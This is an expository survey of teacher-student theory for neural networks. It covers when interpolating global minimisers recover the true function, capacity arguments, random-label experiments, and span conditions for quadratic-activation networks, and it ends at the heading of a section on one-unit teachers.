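# When fitting the training data recovers the true function: global minimisers of wide neural networks

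## What exact recovery means, and a simple test for when it must fail

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is a search for weights that make the function agree with a set of examples. Much of the theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer. An input x, which is a list of d real numbers, goes to m hidden units. Unit j forms the sum wⱼ · x + bⱼ, where the vector wⱼ and the number bⱼ (the bias) are weights, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to the result. The output adds up the units with a further set of weights a₁, …, aₘ:

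f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ · x + bₘ)

The number m is the width of the network. Common activations are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Theorists also study squaring, which is rare in practice but much easier to analyse.

With most real data, nobody knows the true function, so nobody can check whether a trained network has found it. In the teacher-student set-up, the true function is known because a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) traces the classical version to Gardner and Derrida in 1989, and *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) uses a standard modern form. The teacher computes a function f* with m* hidden units and gives each of n inputs xᵢ a noiseless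 label yᵢ = f*(xᵢ). A second network, the student, trains on these pairs. The student's width may differ from the teacher's, and is often much larger in the cases of interest.

Two averages measure how closely the student f matches the teacher f*. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) defines both in the usual way. The empirical risk, or training error, is the mean of (f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))² over the n training examples. The population risk, or generalisation error, is the expected value of (f(x) − f*(x))² on a fresh input from the same distribution. Training uses the empirical risk, but the goal is a low population risk. A student with zero empirical risk is called an interpolator. If some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher, zero is the lowest possible empirical risk, and the interpolators are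 exactly the global minimisers.

Exact recovery means that the student computes the same function as the teacher, though usually the two cannot be expected to have the same weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to weights that leave a network's function unchanged. For example, two hidden units can be swapped, a ReLU unit can have its incoming weights doubled and its outgoing weight halved, and a tanh unit can have the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights flipped. A student wider than its teacher has still more freedom, because a unit with outgoing weight zero can have any incoming weights. Separate work on identifiability studies when the function determines the weights up to changes of this sort. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites results showing that, for deep networks with polynomial activations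 of high enough degree, the function determines typical weights up to reordering and rescaling. The population risk depends only on the function, so changing the weights in these ways does not affect it.

### Linear regression as a first case

Even a student with no hidden layer, f(x) = w · x, can fit the training data without recovering the teacher. Let d = 3 and let the teacher have weights w* = (1, 2, 3). Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with labels 1 and 2. These examples determine the first two weights but leave the third free, so every w = (1, 2, t) is an interpolator. On a fresh input the error is (t − 3)x₃, so the population risk is (t − 3)² times the average of x₃². This risk is zero at t = 3 and grows without limit as t moves away from 3.

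A third example, (0, 0, 1) with label 3, forces t = 3, leaving the teacher as the only solution. But not every third example would do this. If the input had been (1, 1, 0), the label would have been 3, which every point on the line already predicts, so the example would not have ruled out any of them. In general, any interpolator differs from w* by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. The teacher is therefore the only interpolator exactly when the inputs span the whole d-dimensional space, which takes at least d of them.

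*Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the traditional worry about large models with linear regression on too few examples. The model fits the training data perfectly but predicts poorly, unless some further assumption holds, such as that only a few weights are nonzero.

Suppose the same linear student has a hidden layer of 100 units with identity activation and no biases. It now has 300 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, but it can still compute only functions of the form w · x. Three independent examples therefore determine the function, even though they impose only three equations on 400 weights. The solutions form a 397-dimensional surface in weight space, and the weights at every point on it compute the teacher's function.

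This example separates two meanings of "overparameterised" that the literature often conflates. One is that the student has more units than the teacher. The other is that it has more parameters than there are training examples, which is how Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) use the word in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. Emschwiller and colleagues use both meanings in the same paper. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) make the second meaning precise in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*. With D parameters, N examples and q outputs per example, the network is overparameterised when D > qN, and for almost every training set the interpolating weights, if there are any, form a surface of dimension D − qN. The weights on this surface may all compute the same function, as they do in the 100-unit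 linear network.

Among all the functions a student can compute, over all settings of its weights, some agree with the teacher on every training input. The teacher's function is always one of these, and fitting the data guarantees exact recovery only if there are no others. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) describes the same idea in terms of weights, where the set of weights that interpolate the training data contains the set of teacher-equivalent weights and shrinks towards it as examples are added.

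### The capacity test

For many wide networks, a short argument shows that some function other than the true one also fits the training data. Take the n training inputs and one further point x₀. Suppose that for any n + 1 real numbers, some setting of the student's weights produces them as outputs at these points. Then some setting fits all the training labels but gives the wrong value at x₀.

To prove this, we assign the teacher's label f*(xᵢ) to each training input xᵢ and the value f*(x₀) + c to x₀, where c is any nonzero number. By assumption, some student matches all n + 1 values. This student has zero training error but differs from the teacher by c at x₀. Because we can choose any nonzero c, this difference can be as large as we like.

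Networks with continuous activations compute continuous functions, so a student that is wrong at x₀ is also wrong throughout a small ball around it. Its population risk is positive whenever fresh inputs fall in that ball with positive probability. The argument also works with many extra points at once. Brutzkus and colleagues give a version for classification with labels +1 and −1 and with Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. In their theorem, a network with 2k hidden units can fit every labelling of almost any n points in d dimensions once k is at least 2⌈n/(2d − 2)⌉. They conclude that a large enough network has global minima that do arbitrarily badly on a given test set. For 3,000 training points and 1,000 test points in 784 dimensions, the size of their own experiment on images of handwritten digits, twelve hidden units are enough.

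For ReLU networks with real-valued labels, the classical construction is due to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, who fit any labels on n distinct inputs with 2n + d weights:

1. Choose a direction a along which the inputs have distinct projections, and number the inputs so that these projections increase.
2. Use n hidden units that all look along a, with thresholds b₁, …, bₙ interleaved with the projections, so that b₁ lies below the first projection, b₂ between the first and the second, and so on.
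3. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second input only the first two, and the table of unit values on inputs is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal.
4. Such a table is invertible, so one can solve for output weights that give any labels whatever.

Applying this to n + 1 points shows that every ReLU student with at least n + 1 hidden units meets the condition of the capacity test, since surplus units can have output weight zero. Some minimiser is therefore wrong at these widths, even if the teacher is a single unit and however well the inputs are chosen. No sample size can guarantee that every minimiser is correct at every width.

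For ReLU units with biases, meeting the n + 1 point condition is sufficient for exact recovery to fail, but not necessary. Three units along a common direction can form a narrow triangular bump, with height c at x₀ and exactly zero outside a thin slab around it. Because there are finitely many training inputs, we can choose the direction and thickness so that none of them lie in the slab. Adding the bump to the teacher then gives an interpolator with m* + 3 hidden units that is wrong near x₀, however large n is. The bump's slopes are of order c divided by the slab's half-thickness, so a thin slab requires large weights. This is one reason why limiting the size of the weights can change whether recovery fails.

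The argument does not apply when extra width adds no new functions. A linear network of any width computes only functions of the form w · x. Once the training inputs span the space, any other point x₀ is a linear combination of them, and the student's value at x₀ is the same combination of its values on the training inputs. Fitting the training data therefore fixes the value at x₀, so the student cannot also take the value f*(x₀) + c there. Networks with squared activations have a similar limit. Gamarnik and colleagues prove that every interpolator of any width equals the teacher once the matrices xxᵀ, taken over the training inputs, span all symmetric d-by-d matrices. If the capacity test does not rule out recovery, recovery is still not guaranteed, because a student that cannot take every value at x₀ might still be able to take two.

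### Fitting random labels

A 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues made the capacity test hard to ignore. They replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard image classifiers as usual, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little at each step using a few examples. Their main dataset was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%.

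| Network on CIFAR10 | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

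None of these runs used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor.

Fitting one random labelling of the training images does not prove that a network can fit every labelling, and the capacity test also needs points outside the training set. Another experiment in the same paper fills this gap. Only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels were corrupted, and the networks fitted those mixed sets perfectly too. If we treat the uncorrupted images as the training set and the corrupted ones as fresh inputs, the resulting network interpolates the training set but is wrong on nearly all of the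 fresh inputs, so ordinary training has found the bad interpolator described in the proof.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the experiment rules out the possibility that SGD only reaches a small, simple part of what a large network can express. By classical theory, training error would then stay close to test error, so training error on random labels would have been high, which it was not. This capacity is a property of the class of functions, even the class that training actually reaches, so we can infer little from it about the particular function that training returns on true labels. The last column of the table shows that those functions were often good.

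Training can also reach networks that fit correctly labelled data perfectly but generalise poorly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on random labels and then continued on the true ones. A ResNet18 network on CIFAR10 reached 100% training accuracy with or without this pretraining, but its test accuracy was 56.0% with it and 84.8% from an ordinary random start. Adding random crops and flips and a penalty on squared weights almost closed the gap, with test accuracies of 94.2% and 94.7%. The networks classified natural images, and no teacher network generated the labels, so these results illustrate the theory more than they test it.

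### All, most, or the one that training selects

Results on recovery make claims of different strength, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up. The strongest claim is that every network with zero training error recovers the true function. Gamarnik and colleagues conclude this for quadratic networks, and Emschwiller and colleagues prove an approximate form for networks with bounded weights. A claim about every such network requires nothing of the training method except that it reaches zero error.

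A weaker claim is that most interpolators are right. Here "most" refers to a random draw over weights that fit the data, so a function counts for more if more weight settings compute it. Yoshida and colleagues prove that, for networks with analytic activations, a randomly drawn interpolator has zero generalisation error with probability one above a certain number of examples. Wrong interpolators may still exist, but together they have probability zero.

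The remaining claim concerns only the interpolator that training selects. Brutzkus and colleagues prove a claim of this kind for Leaky ReLU networks on data that a linear rule separates with a margin. SGD reaches a global minimum whose test error is at most of order (log n)/n, with a constant that does not depend on the width, even though wide networks of this kind also have global minima that generalise very badly. Disproving the claim about all interpolators therefore does not disprove the claim about most of them or the claim about the selected one. The claim about most interpolators also does not imply the claim about the selected one, because a training method may reach an exceptional solution, as Liu and colleagues arranged.

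With two examples, the "all" claim is false on the line (1, 2, t), and so is the "most" claim, because a random draw from a continuous distribution hits t = 3 with probability zero. For the "selected" claim, Zhang and colleagues show that SGD started from zero weights stays within the span of the training inputs, and so ends at the interpolator of smallest norm, which here is (1, 2, 0). This is wrong for the teacher (1, 2, 3), but would be right for a teacher whose third weight was zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of deep learning that treat a preference for small norm as a reason to expect good predictions when no theorem connects the two. Such a theorem is possible in the teacher-student setting, but it has to assume something about the teacher.

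## Quadratic networks with a full-rank teacher: an exact condition on the inputs

Like linear networks, networks of squared units stop gaining new functions once they are wide enough, even though the functions they compute are not linear in the input. Gamarnik and colleagues study the simplest version, in which neither network has biases and every output weight is one:

f(x) = (w₁ · x)² + … + (wₘ · x)²

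If we stack the vectors w₁, …, wₘ as the rows of an m-by-d weight matrix W, the output is the squared length of Wx, which is xᵀWᵀWx. Writing A for the d-by-d matrix WᵀW gives

f(x) = xᵀAx

We call A the form matrix of the network. It is symmetric, and because xᵀAx is a sum of squares, it is positive semidefinite (PSD), meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. In two dimensions, if A has diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry c, the network computes ax₁² + 2cx₁x₂ + bx₂².

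This expression is quadratic in x and in the weights but linear in the entries of A, so each training example gives one linear equation in A. In general, xᵀAx = ⟨A, xxᵀ⟩, where xxᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of all products xᵢxⱼ and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B. Fitting a quadratic network is therefore a case of matrix sensing, the problem of recovering an unknown matrix from linear measurements of it.

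Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, use the same reduction. They subtract from each squared unit its average over Gaussian inputs and rescale the sum, which leaves the labels linear in the teacher's matrix. They also point out that the labels can determine only this matrix, not the individual weight vectors, because any rotation of the hidden layer leaves A unchanged. For example, two units with weights along the axes give x₁² + x₂², and two units with weights along the diagonals give the same function, since ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = x₁² + x₂². Exact recovery here means finding the teacher's form matrix, which we call A*.

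### An example in two dimensions

Let the teacher compute x₁² + x₂², so that A* is the identity matrix, and let the training inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both labels are 1. A student matrix with diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry c outputs a on the first input and b on the second, so fitting the data requires a = b = 1. Neither output depends on c, because x₁x₂ is zero at both inputs.

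However, c must satisfy −1 ≤ c ≤ 1, because a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and c off the diagonal is PSD exactly when c² ≤ 1. Two hidden units are enough to reach every value in this range, since the weights (1, c) and (0, √(1 − c²)) give the function x₁² + 2cx₁x₂ + x₂².

On a fresh input, this student's output differs from the teacher's by 2cx₁x₂. If the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the average of x₁²x₂² is 1, so the population risk is 4c². At either end of the range, c = 1 or c = −1, the student fits both training examples perfectly, but its risk is 4. This equals the variance of the teacher's output, so the risk is the same as that of always guessing the teacher's average output, 2.

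With a third example, the input (1, 1) with label 2, the student outputs 2 + 2c, so c must be 0 and only the teacher's function remains. Any other input with both coordinates nonzero, such as (1, −1), would also have worked. The input (3, 0) would not have helped, because it gives 9a = 9, which is equivalent to a = 1.

### Both halves of the theorem

The training inputs satisfy the span condition when the matrices x₁x₁ᵀ, …, xₙxₙᵀ span the space of all symmetric d-by-d matrices. As already mentioned, every interpolator then equals the teacher. This is the first half of Theorem 2.10 of Gamarnik and colleagues. The second half is about full-rank teachers. A teacher is full-rank when its weight vectors span the input space, which takes at least d units, or equivalently when every eigenvalue of A* is strictly positive. Without the span condition, every full-rank teacher has an interpolator with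 a different form matrix, at every width from d upwards.

The first half has a short proof. Let A be the form matrix of an interpolator, and let M = A − A*. Since both networks give the same output on every training input, ⟨M, xᵢxᵢᵀ⟩ = 0 for every i. Under the span condition, M is a linear combination of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, so ⟨M, M⟩ = 0. Since ⟨M, M⟩ is the sum of the squared entries of M, every entry is zero and A = A*. This argument does not use the width of the student, the size of its weights, the rank of the teacher or the training method.

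For the second half, suppose that the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ do not span the space of symmetric matrices. Then some nonzero symmetric matrix M is perpendicular to all of them, so xᵢᵀMxᵢ = 0 for every training input. The matrix A* + tM therefore gives the correct label on every training example for any number t. In the two-dimensional example, M had zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, and t was c.

We must still show that some network of squared units has this form matrix. By Weyl's inequality, adding tM to A* moves each eigenvalue by at most |t| times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M. All the eigenvalues of A* are positive, so those of A* + tM are also positive when t is small enough. Any PSD d-by-d matrix can be written as WᵀW with d rows in W, and a wider student can set its remaining rows to zero. This gives a wrong interpolator at every width from d upwards, and its population risk is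 positive whenever the fresh inputs have a probability density.

The condition involves the inputs alone. As Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2025), in *Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations*, the journal version of the paper, remark, one can check it before any training takes place. For each input, write the products xᵢxⱼ with i ≤ j in a row, and compute the rank of the resulting table. In the two-dimensional example the rows contain x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂²:

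| Input | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have rank 2, and all three together have rank 3, the number of free entries in a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix.

### Counting the examples

A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, d on the diagonal and d(d − 1)/2 above it, so the span condition requires at least d(d + 1)/2 examples. The d coordinate vectors and the sums of each pair of them satisfy the condition with exactly that many. For d = 2, these are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

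Random inputs with a joint probability density also work. Theorem 2.12 of Gamarnik and colleagues shows that d(d + 1)/2 such inputs satisfy the span condition with probability one. For a full-rank teacher, d(d + 1)/2 is therefore the uniqueness threshold, the smallest number of examples at which every interpolator computes the same function as the teacher.

Their proof runs as follows:

1. With d(d + 1)/2 inputs, the table of products is square, and the span condition fails only if its determinant is zero.
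2. The determinant is a polynomial in the coordinates of all the inputs. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of volume zero, and random inputs with a density fall in that set with probability zero.
3. It is therefore enough to find one set of inputs with a nonzero determinant. Take d different prime numbers and let the inputs be the vectors of their 0th powers, their 1st powers, their 2nd powers and so on.
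4. The entries in each column of the table are then successive powers of a product of two primes. These products are all different, because factorisation into primes is unique. A table of successive powers of different numbers is called a Vandermonde matrix, and its determinant is never zero.

For d = 2 and the primes 2 and 3, the inputs are (1, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 9). The products are 4, 6 and 9, the table has rows (1, 1, 1), (4, 6, 9) and (16, 36, 81), and its determinant is 30. The coordinate vectors and their pairwise sums would work equally well in step 3, but the primes also handle powers higher than the square.

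The threshold grows with the square of the dimension d. It is 55 for d = 10 and 307,720 for the 784-pixel images that Brutzkus and colleagues used, which is about a hundred times the size of their training set.

*Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations* compares the count with the sample sizes covered by earlier work of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. They proved that every local minimum of a quadratic network's training error is global when n lies between d and a small constant times d². In that range, gradient descent reaches zero training error from any starting point. But the range lies below d(d + 1)/2, where zero training error does not guarantee a low population risk.

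### How wrong an interpolator can be

The population risk has an explicit formula when the coordinates of a fresh input are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. Let μ₂ be the average of the square of a coordinate and μ₄ the average of its fourth power, and again let M = A − A*. Expanding the square of xᵀMx and averaging term by term gives three contributions:

L = μ₂² (sum of the diagonal entries of M)² + (μ₄ − μ₂²)(sum of the squared diagonal entries) + 2μ₂² (sum of the squared off-diagonal entries)

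For standard Gaussian inputs, μ₂ = 1 and μ₄ = 3. In the two-dimensional example, M has zeros on the diagonal and c in both off-diagonal entries, so the formula gives 2 · (c² + c²) = 4c², as before.

If we drop the first contribution and replace the other two coefficients with the smaller of them, we get the lower bound in Theorem 3.1 of Gamarnik and colleagues. The risk is at least min{μ₄ − μ₂², 2μ₂²} times the sum of the squared entries of M. This minimum is 2 for standard Gaussian coordinates and 4/45 for coordinates distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

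The proof of the second half of Theorem 2.10 used a small t, so it might seem that the wrong interpolators are only slightly wrong. Theorem 2.13 excludes this. Whenever n is below d(d + 1)/2, a full-rank teacher has an interpolator with population risk at least

min{μ₄ − μ₂², 2μ₂²} · σ_min(W*)⁴

where σ_min(W*) is the smallest singular value of the teacher's weight matrix, so that its square is the smallest eigenvalue of A*. To find this interpolator, choose the sign of M so that M has a negative eigenvalue, and increase t until an eigenvalue of A* + tM first reaches zero. At that point some vector v of length one satisfies vᵀ(A* + tM)v = 0. Since vᵀA*v is at least σ_min(W*)², the matrix tM must have cancelled at least that much, and the sum of its squared entries is at least σ_min(W*)⁴. The lower bound on the risk then finishes the argument.

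In the two-dimensional example the bound is 2, and the true risk at the end of the range is 4. The interpolators between the teacher and this endpoint have every true risk from 0 to 4, so some of them generalise very well. At the endpoint, c = 1, the student computes (x₁ + x₂)², which needs only one hidden unit, while the teacher needs two. In general the matrix at the endpoint has rank at most d − 1, so a student with d − 1 units can fit all the training data even though no setting of its weights computes the teacher's function.

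Positivity also gives an upper bound on the error, as long as the training inputs span the d-dimensional space. The labels sum to ⟨A, S⟩, where S is the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. Because A is PSD, ⟨A, S⟩ is at least the trace of A times the smallest eigenvalue of S. Every interpolator therefore has a trace of at most the sum of the labels divided by that eigenvalue, and a PSD matrix with bounded trace has bounded entries. In the two-dimensional example, S is the identity matrix and the labels sum to 2, so no interpolator has a trace above 2.

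### Inputs that fail at any sample size

The count d(d + 1)/2 assumes that the inputs have a density. Without one, the examples may not be enough, however many there are. The span condition fails exactly when some nonzero quadratic form xᵀMx is zero at every training input.

In two dimensions such a zero set consists of at most two lines through the origin, so the span condition holds once the inputs lie on at least three different lines. In three dimensions the zero sets include cones such as x₁² + x₂² = x₃². Even if a million training inputs on this cone spanned the whole space in the ordinary sense, a full-rank teacher would still have wrong interpolators. Placing all the inputs on a sphere around the origin does not affect the span condition, because rescaling an input only multiplies xxᵀ by a positive number.

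The failure is worst when the inputs lie in a subspace. Suppose that one pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. If v is the coordinate vector of that pixel, then v · x = 0 at every training input, so the student can add a hidden unit along v with any weight without changing its outputs on the training data. The form matrix A* + tvvᵀ is PSD for every positive t, so the population risk on images where the pixel is not black has no upper limit, whatever the rank of the teacher. If the pixel is also black in all future images, the extra unit has no effect.

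The span condition also fails, less obviously, when every entry of every input is 1 or −1, even if the training set contains all such inputs. Together these inputs span the whole space, but their squared coordinates all equal 1, so the form x₁² − x₂² is zero at each of them. In two dimensions, with the teacher x₁² + x₂² again, the student (1 + t)x₁² + (1 − t)x₂² outputs 2 at all four points (±1, ±1) for any t between −1 and 1. At (1, 0), the student outputs 1 + t, but the teacher outputs 1.

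Recovery is possible on the ±1 points. There xᵀAx depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries of A and on its off-diagonal entries, which makes 1 + d(d − 1)/2 unknowns, or 46 for d = 10. Enough examples determine all of these, and every interpolator then gives the right answer on every ±1 input. The risk formula leads to the same conclusion, because μ₂ and μ₄ are both 1, so the coefficient μ₄ − μ₂² vanishes and changes to the diagonal that sum to zero do not affect the risk. Whether this counts as recovering the teacher depends on whether fresh inputs can have other values.

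Emschwiller and colleagues handle this case by counting the values a coordinate can take. If a coordinate takes s values, its powers above s − 1 are combinations of lower ones, so their polynomial features omit them. This removes the squares when there are two values but keeps them when there are three, such as −1, 0 and 1. Part (a) of their Theorem 3.3 covers random inputs of this kind and states that teacher and student agree at every x in d-dimensional space. This is too strong for ±1 inputs, because the student (1 + t)x₁² + (1 − t)x₂² equals 2 at every ±1 point for any t but changes with t wherever x₁² ≠ x₂². For these inputs, agreement is guaranteed only on the ±1 points. The theorem also requires far more examples than there are unknowns. For one hidden layer of squared units, it holds with high probability given more than d⁴⁸ examples, times a constant that depends on the input distribution.

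### Extra width adds no new functions

A student with m squared units can represent exactly the PSD form matrices of rank at most m. When m is below d, each additional unit makes new functions available. At m = d the student can represent every PSD form matrix, so further units only add new ways to write the same functions.

A student with 1,000 hidden units and 10-dimensional inputs has 10,000 weights, but 55 numbers determine its function, and 55 examples with continuous random inputs leave only one possible function. With a ten-unit teacher, this student is overparameterised in both senses, yet it has no bad interpolators. Gamarnik and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why very wide networks need not overfit. The explanation depends on the quadratic activation, and the capacity test rules it out for ReLU students of unlimited width.

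The reduction to A also makes it possible to find the teacher without the usual training. *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (2020) describes fitting a network with as many hidden units as input dimensions as linear least squares on quadratic features, followed by an eigendecomposition to get the weights. When there is no noise and the span condition holds, one solves the linear equations for A, finds its eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors vₖ, and sets the kth unit's weight vector to √λₖ vₖ. The square roots exist because the equations' only solution, A*, is PSD.

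### Higher powers

The same argument works for other polynomial activations, with a longer list of products. If every unit raises its sum to the power p, the network computes a homogeneous polynomial of degree p, meaning that every term is a product of exactly p coordinates, with repeats allowed. Such a polynomial in d variables has (d + p − 1)!/(p!(d − 1)!) coefficients, which is d(d + 1)/2 for p = 2. The prime-number construction still gives one set of inputs that determines all the coefficients, because products of p primes are different whenever their factors are. Continuous random inputs therefore determine the coefficients with probability one once there are at least as many examples as coefficients.

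Emschwiller and colleagues prove the general result in part (b) of their Theorem 3.3. It allows any polynomial activation of degree k, including lower-degree terms, and several hidden layers. With L hidden layers, the output is a polynomial of degree at most k^L, so they count the coefficients of every degree from 0 to k^L. With at least that many continuous random inputs, every interpolator equals the teacher with probability one, whatever its width. For one hidden layer and d = 10, the two counts compare as follows.

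| Degree of the activation | Pure power: terms of that degree only | General polynomial: all terms up to that degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 66 |
| 3 | 220 | 286 |
| 4 | 715 | 1,001 |

A network with two hidden layers of squared units computes homogeneous polynomials of degree 4, so 715 examples are enough when d = 10. Fewer may suffice, because the network might not be able to produce every such polynomial.

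The width beyond which extra units add no new functions also depends on the power. For the square, it is d. For higher powers, if output weights can have either sign, a width equal to the number of coefficients in a polynomial of that degree is always enough, because that many powers of linear functions can form a basis for all such polynomials. For cubes and d = 10, a student with 220 units can therefore compute everything that a wider one can.

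For a fixed degree p, the counts grow roughly like d to the power p, which soon becomes impractical. When Emschwiller and colleagues fitted degree-two polynomials to images, they kept only products of neighbouring pixels because the full list of coefficients was too long.

### Teachers without full rank, and the signs of the output weights

The second half of Theorem 2.10 requires a full-rank teacher, and a small change to the two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the inputs are still (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the teacher computes x₁², so that A* has entries a = 1 and b = c = 0. The labels are then 1 and 0, and fitting them gives a = 1 and b = 0. A PSD matrix must have c² ≤ ab, so c = 0. A* is therefore the only PSD matrix that fits both examples, even though the span condition fails and the threshold for a full-rank teacher is 3 examples.

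This example constrains the network more than usual because its label is 0. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so Wx = 0 for the input x = (0, 1). This determines two entries of A instead of one. A full-rank teacher never produces the label 0 on a nonzero input.

This saving disappears if the student can also choose output weights a₁, …, aₘ of either sign. With m ≥ d units, its form matrix can then be any symmetric matrix. In the example, the student (x₁ + cx₂)² − c²x₂² = x₁² + 2cx₁x₂ fits both labels for every c, and its population risk on Gaussian inputs is 4c², which is unbounded. In general, whenever the span condition fails, A* + tM is an allowed form matrix for every t, whatever the rank of A*. The span condition is therefore necessary for every teacher, and it requires at least d(d + 1)/2 examples. The condition is still sufficient, because the proof of the first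 half does not need positivity.

If the signs of the output weights are fixed in advance, d positive and d negative weights are enough to produce every symmetric matrix, because separate groups of units can produce the positive and negative eigenvalues. The result of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues on fitting arbitrary labels also requires at least d output weights of each sign, and therefore at least 2d units.

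In the 2019 version of the paper by Gamarnik and colleagues, the distinction matters for Corollary 2.11, which extends Theorem 2.10 to networks with output weights. The second half of the corollary omits the theorem's rank assumption, although its proof applies the theorem. By the argument just given, the conclusion still holds for students with output weights of either sign, but the teacher x₁² is a counterexample for students with only nonnegative output weights.

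With odd powers, the signs of the output weights don't affect which functions a wide enough network can compute. For example, (−w · x)³ = −(w · x)³, so negating a cubic unit's incoming weights has the same effect as negating its output weight. A wide enough cubic student can therefore compute every homogeneous cubic polynomial even if all its output weights are one. So for d = 10 it needs 220 examples to recover any teacher, however simple.

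For squared units with positive output weights, if the teacher lacks full rank, whether fitting the data recovers it depends on more than the span of the inputs. Suppose the teacher is again x₁², but the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both labels are 1, and the student (1 − s)x₁² + sx₂² fits them for every s between 0 and 1. The span condition fails as it did for the earlier pair of inputs, but this time positivity still allows a range of wrong interpolators. Continuous random inputs are more like this second pair, because they produce the label 0 with probability zero. In two dimensions, recovering even this teacher takes three such inputs, though in higher dimensions fewer than d(d + 1)/2 can be enough to determine a teacher with few units.

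## Quadratic networks with a narrow teacher: when fewer examples leave one solution

With the teacher x₁², positivity left only one interpolator for some inputs even though the span condition failed. This can happen whenever the teacher is narrow, meaning it has fewer units than the input has dimensions. Suppose again that the student has at least d units and that all output weights are positive. Let the teacher have m* < d units with linearly independent weight vectors, so that A* has rank m*.

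### How positivity removes wrong solutions

Let d = 3 and let the teacher again compute x₁². The span condition now requires six examples. Take only five, with inputs (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, 0, 0). Every label is 1. All five inputs satisfy x₂² = x₃², and x₂² − x₃² is, up to scale, the only quadratic form that is zero at all of them. The quadratic forms that fit the data are therefore

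x₁² + t(x₂² − x₃²)

Unless t = 0, one of the last two coefficients is negative, so the form is not a sum of squares. The teacher is therefore the only interpolator, even though the span condition fails. If the teacher were the full-rank form x₁² + x₂² + x₃², every t between −1 and 1 would give an interpolator.

Replacing the input (1, 0, 0) with (1, √2, 0), whose label is also 1, changes the form that is zero at all five inputs to x₂² + x₃² − 2x₁². The student (1 − 2t)x₁² + tx₂² + tx₃² then fits the data for every t between 0 and ½. At t = ½ it does not depend on x₁, the only coordinate that the teacher depends on. Whether five examples are enough to determine the teacher therefore depends on the inputs. Small changes to the inputs do not affect either outcome, so five Gaussian inputs produce each with positive probability.

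In general, we can choose coordinates so that the teacher uses only the first m* of them. We then divide M = A − A* into blocks. Let P be the m*-by-m* block for the teacher's coordinates, R the block for the other d − m* coordinates, and Q the block that links the two groups. If the teacher ignores a vector v, then vᵀA*v = 0, so vᵀMv = vᵀAv, which cannot be negative. R must therefore be PSD. P and Q are much less constrained, because if all the eigenvalues of R are positive, A* + tM is PSD for small positive t whatever P and Q are. In the example, R had eigenvalues 1 and −1 for the first set of inputs, and 1 and 1 for the second.

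The fewer units the teacher has, the larger R is, and the more of M the requirement restricts. If the teacher is zero everywhere, R is the whole of M, all labels are 0, and d linearly independent inputs are enough to force A = 0.

### A theorem for one teacher unit

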